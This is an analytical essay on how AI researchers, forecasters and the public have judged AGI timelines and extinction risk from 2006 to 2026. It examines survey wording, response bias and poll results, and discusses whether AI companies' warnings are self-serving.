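Perplexity is hard to manipulate if an outsider chooses fresh text, and it improves smoothly, so it could serve as a common measure of progress in pretraining, but it would be a poor guide to how far a model exceeds people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that even small language models beat people at guessing the next token, though they were far less capable at most other things. A small change in perplexity can also accompany a large change in ability. If the average penalty falls from 2 to 1.64, perplexity falls from 7.4 to 5.2. By Kaplan's formula, the average penalty differed by about the same proportion between the two versions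 of GPT-3 that performed so differently at addition. Reinforcement learning and better harnesses can add abilities without improving perplexity. OpenAI says, however, that it would also use other evaluations, and that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the model.

### Whether the warnings are self-serving

People have suspected the companies' motives from the start. On the day the extinction statement came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and investors want powerful products. That October, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they wanted rules that would burden their open-source competitors.

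The events of 2026 give both suspicions some support. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, between Amodei's two essays, in the largest stock-market listing in history. Amodei also backs tighter chip export controls, which would handicap his Chinese rivals. But he wants his proposed law to apply only to the most advanced developers, which would make it a poor way to suppress small competitors. He also wants regulators to be able to block a company from training or releasing a model, a risk that few investors would welcome.

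Commercial motives explain even less about the warnings of people who have left the companies or never worked for them. Hinton gave up his job at Google, and Bengio and Russell made their careers in universities. Coxon resigned before his shares in Anthropic had vested, according to an NDTV report from September. A warning is more informative when the speaker loses something by giving it. Suppose an executive would warn the public 80% of the time if the danger were serious and 50% of the time if it were not. The warning should then raise the odds of serious danger by a factor of only 1.6. If a researcher would resign in protest 5% of the time if the danger were serious and 0.5% of the time if it were not, a resignation should raise the odds tenfold. Among thousands of employees, however, a few would probably resign even if the danger were small, so the number of resignations matters more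 than any single one. Sincere people can also make the same mistake, especially if they trained in the same laboratories and read the same arguments.

Samrat X and Sharma suggest that the executives may be trying to fool the public and that AI may be dangerous anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* makes a more specific complaint, which doesn't depend on Amodei's sincerity. Anthropic hopes to set a safety example that other companies will copy, and its example is most influential if it is ahead, but getting ahead makes its rivals hurry. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate. Amodei admits that leading the race accelerates the field, but thinks the company's record justifies the strategy.

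The signatures don't show that most AI researchers support either side. The organizers of each statement collected names from people who agreed with it, and nobody counted those who read it and declined. The 1,386 employees who signed in July came from companies that employ many thousands. Some of their colleagues may have kept quiet because they disagreed, and others because they worried about their jobs. The statements also had different aims, so a researcher who signed the extinction statement might believe that AGI is forty years away, or agree with Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that it is the wrong thing to build.

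## What surveys of AI researchers and forecasters show

A survey can describe a profession's views better than an open letter because it also counts people who disagree, as long as enough of those invited reply and they all interpret the question the same way. Surveys of AI researchers have often had too few replies and questions that respondents interpreted differently, but they are still the best available record of how opinion across the field has changed since the mid-2000s.

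### Surveys from 2006 to 2026

The earliest polls surveyed people attending conferences. In July 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded the field. Attendees voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 votes, 41% were for more than 50 years and 41% for never. In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers interested in building AGI. The respondents' median estimate of when AI would have an even chance of passing the Turing test, by conversing so well that people took it for a human, was 2040, and for research worthy of a Nobel prize it was 2045. The results of the two polls differ more because of their audiences than because of the three years between them, since people who travel to a conference on AGI mostly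 think it is possible.

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups, including people who had attended AGI conferences and the 100 most cited AI researchers. They asked when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate for a 50% chance of this was 2040 overall and 2050 among the most cited researchers.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the longest series since then. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals, whatever they think of AGI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 round. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) repeated almost all of its questions, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) described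 the 2023 round as the largest survey of its kind. The group carried out a fourth round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives its main results. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported another team's 2019 survey of researchers, which used a reworded definition.

Three other surveys asked different questions. For a 2025 report, AAAI asked researchers whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, and published the spring 2026 results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews, a computer security website, polled 103 researchers in October 2026.

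Each date in the table is the year by which respondents gave the event a 50% chance of happening. The last column shows medians unless otherwise noted.

| Fieldwork | Who answered (response rate) | Question | Answer | Chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 members of the audience | When machines can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% over 50 years, 41% never | – |
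| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 attendees | When AI passes the Turing test | 2040 | – |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups (31%) | When machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | 18% (mean) |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors (21%) | When unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers (HLMI) | 2061 | 5% |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | AI and machine-learning researchers | When machines can do every or almost every human task | 2060 | – |
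| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors (17%) | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2060 | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors (15%) | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2047 | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors (10%) | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2042 | 10% |
| AAAI, report of 2025 | 475 researchers | Whether scaling up current approaches will yield AGI | 76% unlikely or very unlikely | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Panel of experts and superforecasters | When most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, if they do before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | – |
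| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 researchers | When AGI will exist | Median answer: in three to five years | – |

Only the four AI Impacts rounds used wording similar enough to form a series. The forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before October 2023. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those months. But AI Impacts had also recruited researchers who published in six conferences and journals instead of two, so part of the change may come from asking different people. The 2019 survey suggests that forecasts really were stable before 2022. Its organizers resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents and found that their date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

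The headline dates also hide how they arise. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each participant supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. The group fitted a smooth curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) to each person's answers, giving that person's probability that HLMI exists by year *t*, and then averaged the curves of all *N* people:

*F*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*)

This average reaches 50% in 2047. If just under half of researchers were sure HLMI would arrive by 2035 and the rest were sure it would not arrive before 2120, the average would stay just below 50% for 85 years. If a few researchers then changed their minds, the 50% date could move from 2120 to 2035. Real answers are spread more evenly, but a single year still wrongly suggests that researchers agree.

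### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asked some participants when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others when they expected the full automation of labour. It defined full automation as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The two groups' answers were decades apart in every round.

| Round | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
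|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. Each participant saw only one of the questions, so none had to notice the conflict.

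Portfolio reports that the surveyors do not know why the gap is so large. The order of the questions may contribute. Participants in the occupations group first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. It isn't obvious which person is thinking more clearly, because the one with a job in mind may remember difficulties that the other overlooks, or may confuse what machines can do with what employers and customers will accept.

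The gap between the answers about tasks and occupations matters more than the five-year change between the last two rounds. A journalist could report the December 2024 forecast for human-level AI as 2042 or 2098, depending on whether they used the question about tasks or the one about occupations. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the questions and quoting a range, with a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That is a more honest summary, but it hides the contradiction between the answers. Between 2022 and December 2024, the forecast dates moved closer under both wordings, by 18 years for tasks and 66 years for occupations.

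The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This looks easier to build than HLMI because it needn't do physical work or be cheaper than people. Yet the median expert on the institute's panel expects it in 2050, eight years after the date for HLMI in AI Impacts' latest survey.

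Moreover, the 2050 date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. On that assumption, the chance that they will agree is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). Part of the delay relative to AI Impacts may come from the requirements that the system be on sale and that most panellists recognize it, whereas AI Impacts told participants to ignore adoption. The rest is presumably due to differences in who was asked.

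### Doubts about scaling and early dates

The AAAI result seems to contradict these dates, since 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. But the question concerned one route, and researchers can expect somebody to find another. Suppose that a researcher gives scaling alone a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2042. If it fails, she thinks there is a 40% chance that new ideas will succeed by then. Her overall chance is

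0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52

She would answer "unlikely" to AAAI and still give a date before 2042.

The Cybernews poll suggests that some researchers think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough but expect it soon. In that poll, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, for a total of 66%. But 52.4% also said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Together, these shares exceed 118%, so at least 18% of respondents must be in both groups. People who think AGI already exists are unlikely to think it still needs a breakthrough, so most of the overlap probably consists of people who expect the breakthrough soon.

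The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. A respondent in 2025 could reasonably have thought the phrase excluded a language model with long reinforcement learning, a large harness and thousands of cooperating agents. If such a system became AGI, both the respondent and the company that built it could claim to have been right about current approaches. The AAAI figure is therefore good evidence that researchers doubted the simplest version of scaling, but it is of little use for estimating how long they expected AGI to take.

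Cybernews' numbers are not very reliable. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of almost ten percentage points on a result near 50%, and the poll accepted anyone who had contributed to papers on AI, including preprints. Respondents were more cautious about superintelligence. Only 5.9% thought it existed, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% said it would need a breakthrough.

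### From human level to superintelligence

Researchers who expect HLMI do not usually expect superintelligence to follow at once. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 282 participants to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years and within thirty years. The median answers were 10% and 60%. Müller and Bostrom asked a similar question a decade earlier and got medians of 10% and 75%, so the two-year estimate was the same in both surveys despite the large improvement in AI between them.

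Belief in rapid progress again depended on how the question was worded. AI Impacts asked 299 people to judge the argument that a feedback loop, with AI systems doing nearly all research, would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. 53% gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. A different group, asked for the probability of a tenfold acceleration within two years of high-level machine intelligence, gave a median of 20%. The shorter period explains part of the difference. People probably also find it easier to agree with an argument laid out step by step than with a bare prediction.

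For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, a difference that doesn't show in survey averages. Company researchers know the newest systems better but have more incentive to believe in them, so the interviews can't show which group is right.

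### Estimates of extinction risk

AI Impacts first asked researchers in 2016 how good or bad the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be. Their median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. Later rounds also asked directly about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", though the wording of this question varied in 2023.

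| What participants estimated in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| If HLMI exists, its long-run effect is extremely bad | 5% | 9% |

Participants gave a higher median probability to extinction from an inability to control AI than to extinction from AI advances in general. An inability to control AI is one of several ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. People often judge a specific story more likely than a general category because the story is easier to imagine.

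Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes an objection to the whole approach from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI. He declined a 2023 invitation after reading the questions because he thought many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He thinks asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. AI Impacts answers in its *FAQ* that four different questions produced similar medians.

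The evidence partly supports both sides. The medians are close, which would be surprising if the wording alone had created the worry, but the means differ. For the last question in the table, participants had to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and they gave the worst 9% on average. When asked only about extinction or disempowerment, they gave it 16.2% on average, even though they weren't asked to assume that HLMI exists. People seem to assign less probability to disaster when they can see the alternatives.

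The latest rise in the median also exaggerates how much opinion changed. The median doubled from 5% to 10% between October 2023 and December 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. Portfolio reports that 51% of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question in December 2024 gave at least 10%. If 2% of the 1,489 had answered 5% instead, the combined median would have been below 10%.

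The spread of individual answers is more striking. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk then put the same question to 241 language models. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, with a median of 10%. He thinks the models largely repeat what people have written, including published surveys, and warns that they may convey a consensus that people do not share. If future survey respondents ask a chatbot before answering, they could be repeating the results of an earlier survey.

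Survey results also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds, with 272 participants in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if the world carried on as usual. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. That figure is less alarming than it seems next to AI Impacts' results, because a catastrophe in this study could mean either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. A few very bad cyberattacks might cost that much and leave nearly everyone alive.

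Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes.

### Who replies and who doesn't

At most about a fifth of the people AI Impacts invited have replied in any round, and in December 2024 only a tenth did. Low response rates could bias the results if those who reply differ from those who don't. Dietterich, for example, didn't take part because he disagreed with the premise, and there may be many others like him.

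Suppose researchers who put the risk of extinction at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues. If they made up 34% of those invited, they would supply 51% of the answers. If they were five times as likely to reply, they would need to make up only 17% of those invited to supply the same share. The surveys could therefore considerably overstate the share of worried researchers, but the true share could be tiny only if the difference in willingness to reply were extreme.

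AI Impacts has tried to limit the bias that arises when some people don't answer its surveys. In 2023 it offered payment to a small random group, compared their response rate with that of an unpaid group, and then decided to pay every participant $50. Payment gives people a reason to reply even if the topic bores them. AI Impacts also checked whether prominent researchers stayed away. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee, but their answers were similar, with 59% giving at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all participants. The share was lower, at 48%, among people with at least 20 years in their field. These checks give some reassurance that differences in seniority didn't skew the results much, but they don't measure the opinions of people who never answered.

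Surveys may also be biased towards optimism about what AI can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people who expect a field to succeed may be more likely to join it. However, the December 2024 survey probably included too few people from the leading companies. Portfolio attributes this to the companies publishing less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. If company researchers expect faster progress, as the interviews by Field and colleagues suggest, having too few of them makes the survey's predicted dates later.

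Much of what the public hears from company researchers comes through even more selective channels. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes twelve interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, published in 2026 with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda put it at at least 10%. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. Some insiders explain in the interviews why they are afraid, but the sample can't be used to estimate how many share that fear.

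### Old answers and failed forecasts

AI Impacts published its latest round 21 months after collecting the answers. The participants replied two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. By March 2026, METR had measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The same people might now give a much earlier date than 2042, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had seen most of that progress when they answered in spring 2026, and their median was later than 2042.

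Those experts seem to have underestimated progress in the short term. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a value of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already about five-sixths of the expected increase.

The median expert also expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters expected this by 2028. Growing from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings, so the experts' forecast implies at least a year and a half per doubling, compared with seven months over METR's whole series. Progress could slow this much, for instance if spending on chips stops growing so fast, but the experts would need a good reason to expect the slowdown to begin immediately.

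Some earlier forecasts can also be checked. In 2016 researchers expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. ChatGPT was writing passable essays by the end of 2022. It is too early to judge the same researchers' forecasts for harder tasks. They expected AI to outperform people at retail work by 2031, at writing a bestseller by 2049 and at surgery by 2053. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. The proofs of autumn 2026 came 14 years before that date, though mathematicians directed the work and the Clay Mathematics Institute has awarded no prize.

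Superforecasters have excellent records on politics and economics, but they did worse than experts on a prominent question about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of the gold-medal score it achieved at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, while superforecasters gave it 2.3%. If this were the only evidence, someone who had trusted both groups equally should then have favoured the experts by nearly four to one. Both groups forecast poorly, but one question is a small test, and events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 2.3% chance still happen about once in every 43 such forecasts.

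In the same tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The organizers asked participants to debate for months and rewarded persuasive arguments, but the two groups' estimates barely converged. The Olympiad result is a reason to give the superforecasters less weight on how fast AI will improve. It has much less bearing on whether capable AI would kill everyone, a question on which nobody has a record of accurate forecasts.

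### Changes since 2016

Most of the rise in researchers' support for AI safety research came before ChatGPT appeared. The share of participants in AI Impacts' surveys who thought society should give this research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, then to 70% in 2023 and 72% in December 2024. Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) have moved 19 years earlier since 2016, but almost all of that shift came after the summer of 2022. Concern about safety therefore didn't grow simply because HLMI seemed nearer.

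The Forecasting Research Institute can track individual panellists, so it can compare rounds without the results being affected by changes in who responded. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked panellists to rate AI's likely effect by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These were small increases over nine months in which the time horizons of the best models grew severalfold.

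Support for slowing AI progress did not grow between the last two AI Impacts surveys. The surveyors asked participants which pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity.

| Preferred pace | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster | 38% | 34% |

Within the first row, the share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%.

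The Cybernews poll of October 2026, which followed the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's call for a slower pace, gave different results. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, according to Alliancy. Playtech's headline mentions the 40%, while *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favour slowing or stopping. Opinion may well have shifted that far in two years, but Cybernews asked a different question of far fewer people. Almost half of its respondents also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, so many of those who want to slow down presumably expect a good outcome and think haste could spoil it.

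## What the public has thought since the early 2000s

Pollsters rarely asked ordinary people about AI before about 2014, and hardly ever asked the same question twice. Our World in Data still describes long-run, comparable data on the subject as rare. Newspaper coverage is the best substitute for the early 2000s, but newspapers and their readers seem to have disagreed about AI.

### Newspaper coverage and the first polls

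For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million New York Times articles published from 1986 to 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three people to rate each one as optimistic or pessimistic and to mark specific hopes and fears. Coverage was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, shortly after the newspaper's front-page story on the AAAI panel that Horvitz had convened. The topics most closely associated with AI included vacuum cleaners, drones and nanotechnology in 2000–2004, and driverless vehicles and "doomsday" in 2010–2015.

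Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, but the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. The raters found only 231 such mentions, and Fast and Horvitz counted a mention even if only one of the three raters saw it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs marked as expressing concern about military uses of AI, about one in five did not express that concern. However, a constant error rate would not create an upward trend, and Reddit posts showed a similar rise between 2010 and 2015.

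The public was less optimistic than the newspaper. In 1987, when the firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans what effect AI would have on society if scientists managed to develop it, 39% expected more harm than good and 20% expected more good than harm (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). When Monmouth repeated the question in 2015, 42% expected more harm and 11% more good. Newspaper coverage is therefore useful evidence of when readers began to hear about losing control of AI, but not of how they felt about AI in general.

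### Questions asked more than once

Two polls may differ because of their wording, so only repeated questions are good evidence of change. The table shows results from Monmouth, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and the polling firm YouGov. YouGov asked how concerned people were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's later figures come from YouGov (2023) and MarketingProfs.

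| Question to US adults | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Monmouth: very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence | 44% (2015), 55% (January 2023) |
| Monmouth: AI would do more harm than good | 42% (2015), 41% (January 2023) |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (December 2022), 52% (summer 2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
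| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024) |

Monmouth's 11-point rise is probably not due to chance. The margins of error were 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 in 2023, so the margin for the difference between them is about

√(3.1² + 5.7²) ≈ 6.5 points

The rise could have happened at any time in those eight years. ChatGPT had been out for only two months when the second poll was taken, and 40% of respondents had not heard of it or anything similar. People who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing.

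In Pew's surveys, concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, a period that included the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement. It has hardly changed since, although AI has improved greatly. Many people may have formed an opinion in 2023 and kept it. But Pew offers only three main answers, so its surveys would not show a change from mild to severe concern.

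Groups can also move in opposite directions while the overall figure stays about the same. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, put the figures at 61% and 44%. Gallup found a similar split by age. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, while the national figure was almost the same in both years. If adults under 30 are about a fifth of all adults, the share among those 30 and over must have fallen by about five points.

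Worry about jobs has grown. Pew found that the share of people expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup's figure for the next ten years rose from 73% to 79% in a year. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share rose from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026. The three pollsters asked different questions, so they are unlikely to have found the same trend by chance.

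### When people expect human-level AI

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published the most detailed early survey in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). In June 2018, YouGov asked 2,000 American adults on their behalf about high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had given a 50% chance by 2061, though for a stricter version that had to do every task. Among Zhang and Dafoe's respondents, 26% expected a good outcome and 34% expected a bad one, including 12% who expected an extremely bad one, possibly human extinction.

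By spring 2026 the public seemed to expect slower progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a sample of the public when AI would manage software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. Their median answer was 2037, seven years later than the experts'. This doesn't prove the public has become more sceptical since 2018, because a person can easily imagine human-level machines by 2028 and still be cautious about predicting a specific test result. Many people also probably have no fixed timetable in mind.

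Gallup reports that Americans still think AI performs worse than people at every task covered in both its 2023 and 2026 surveys, including driving and medical advice. Fewer think so than in 2023, mostly because more now consider AI about equal to people. Public worry about AI therefore does not seem to depend on a belief that machines already outperform people.

### How likely people think extinction is

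Polls from 2026 give very different impressions of how many Americans fear extinction. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes the first poll in the next table. The second is a Politico poll covered in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), and the third is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
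|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | US adults | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

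Some of the difference between 27% and 73% may reflect a real change in opinion, because the first poll came before the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's call to slow down. But the wording must explain a lot of it. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be concerned about it, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. "Could potentially threaten" is also a much weaker claim than "likely".

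Headlines can make the answers even less clear. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* adds together the top three answers in Politico's poll, including "moderate". Without "moderate", the total is 37%. One person might use "moderate" for a 1% chance of extinction and another for 30%, so these results can't be compared directly with researchers' median estimates of 5% or 10%.

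Most people also worry more about how humans will use AI than about AI acting on its own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, reports the two concerns in the same order.

### Worry without priority

Jain's poll asked voters to name their top issues as well as their fears. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't rank it that high. By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. AI was therefore a top-two issue for about 7% of those who thought extinction likely and about 5% of everyone else. Voters who expected AI to end humanity were apparently hardly any more likely than others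 to treat it as a leading political issue, though rounding makes the exact comparison uncertain.

Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Some people may also say extinction is likely without having thought much about it. A crisis could change voters' priorities quickly. This poll came before most of the summer's alarming news.

Results are similar when polls compare AI with other dangers. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, 9–16% chose robots or AI, while 53–65% chose nuclear war. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked American voters whether economic disruption or loss of control worried them more, and they leaned towards economic disruption.

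### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Most Americans already thought AI was developing too fast before the events of summer 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published on 8 October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also reports that about 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The two polls used different wording, so a small change in opinion is possible, but they show no sign of a large one.

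Polls are less clear on how much people want to slow AI development. Quinnipiac found that 30% favoured stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% favoured slowing it. Politico found that 48% favoured a pause and 31% favoured continuing. CBS News reported that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

These results are compatible because the polls offered different choices. A stop that lasts until someone has evaluated the systems is not permanent. If a poll offers only a pause or continued development, people who prefer a slower pace have to choose the closer option. The two polls would match if everyone in Quinnipiac's 30% chose Politico's pause, along with about 18 percentage points of the 47% who wanted to slow down, and the rest chose to continue or said they didn't know.

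Support for limits may also be weaker than it looks, because pollsters seldom ask people to give anything up. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but a slowdown is little sacrifice for the majority who think AI is moving too fast. A harder test would mention how a slowdown could affect something people want. For example, CBS News found that most Americans also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, which would be hard to do during a slowdown unless China slowed down too.

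### How advocacy groups' wording matters

Groups that want stricter rules commission many of the polls on superintelligence. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that supports such rules, had YouGov survey 1,118 Americans. According to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*, 63% said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. Many respondents had probably never considered the question, and this wording presents superintelligence as something a government might need to prevent. Asking whether the government should stop American companies from building AI that could cure diseases might get a very different answer, even though both questions could describe the same law.

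An organization can also influence the results through the arguments people read first, the answers it leaves out and the questions it chooses to publish. But a sponsor's interest doesn't make a result wrong. The same institute's August 2023 poll, covered in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, found that 72% favored slowing AI down and 8% favored speeding it up. Similarly, 71% said AI was moving too fast in an Economist/YouGov poll of May 2026, mentioned by YouGov (2026).

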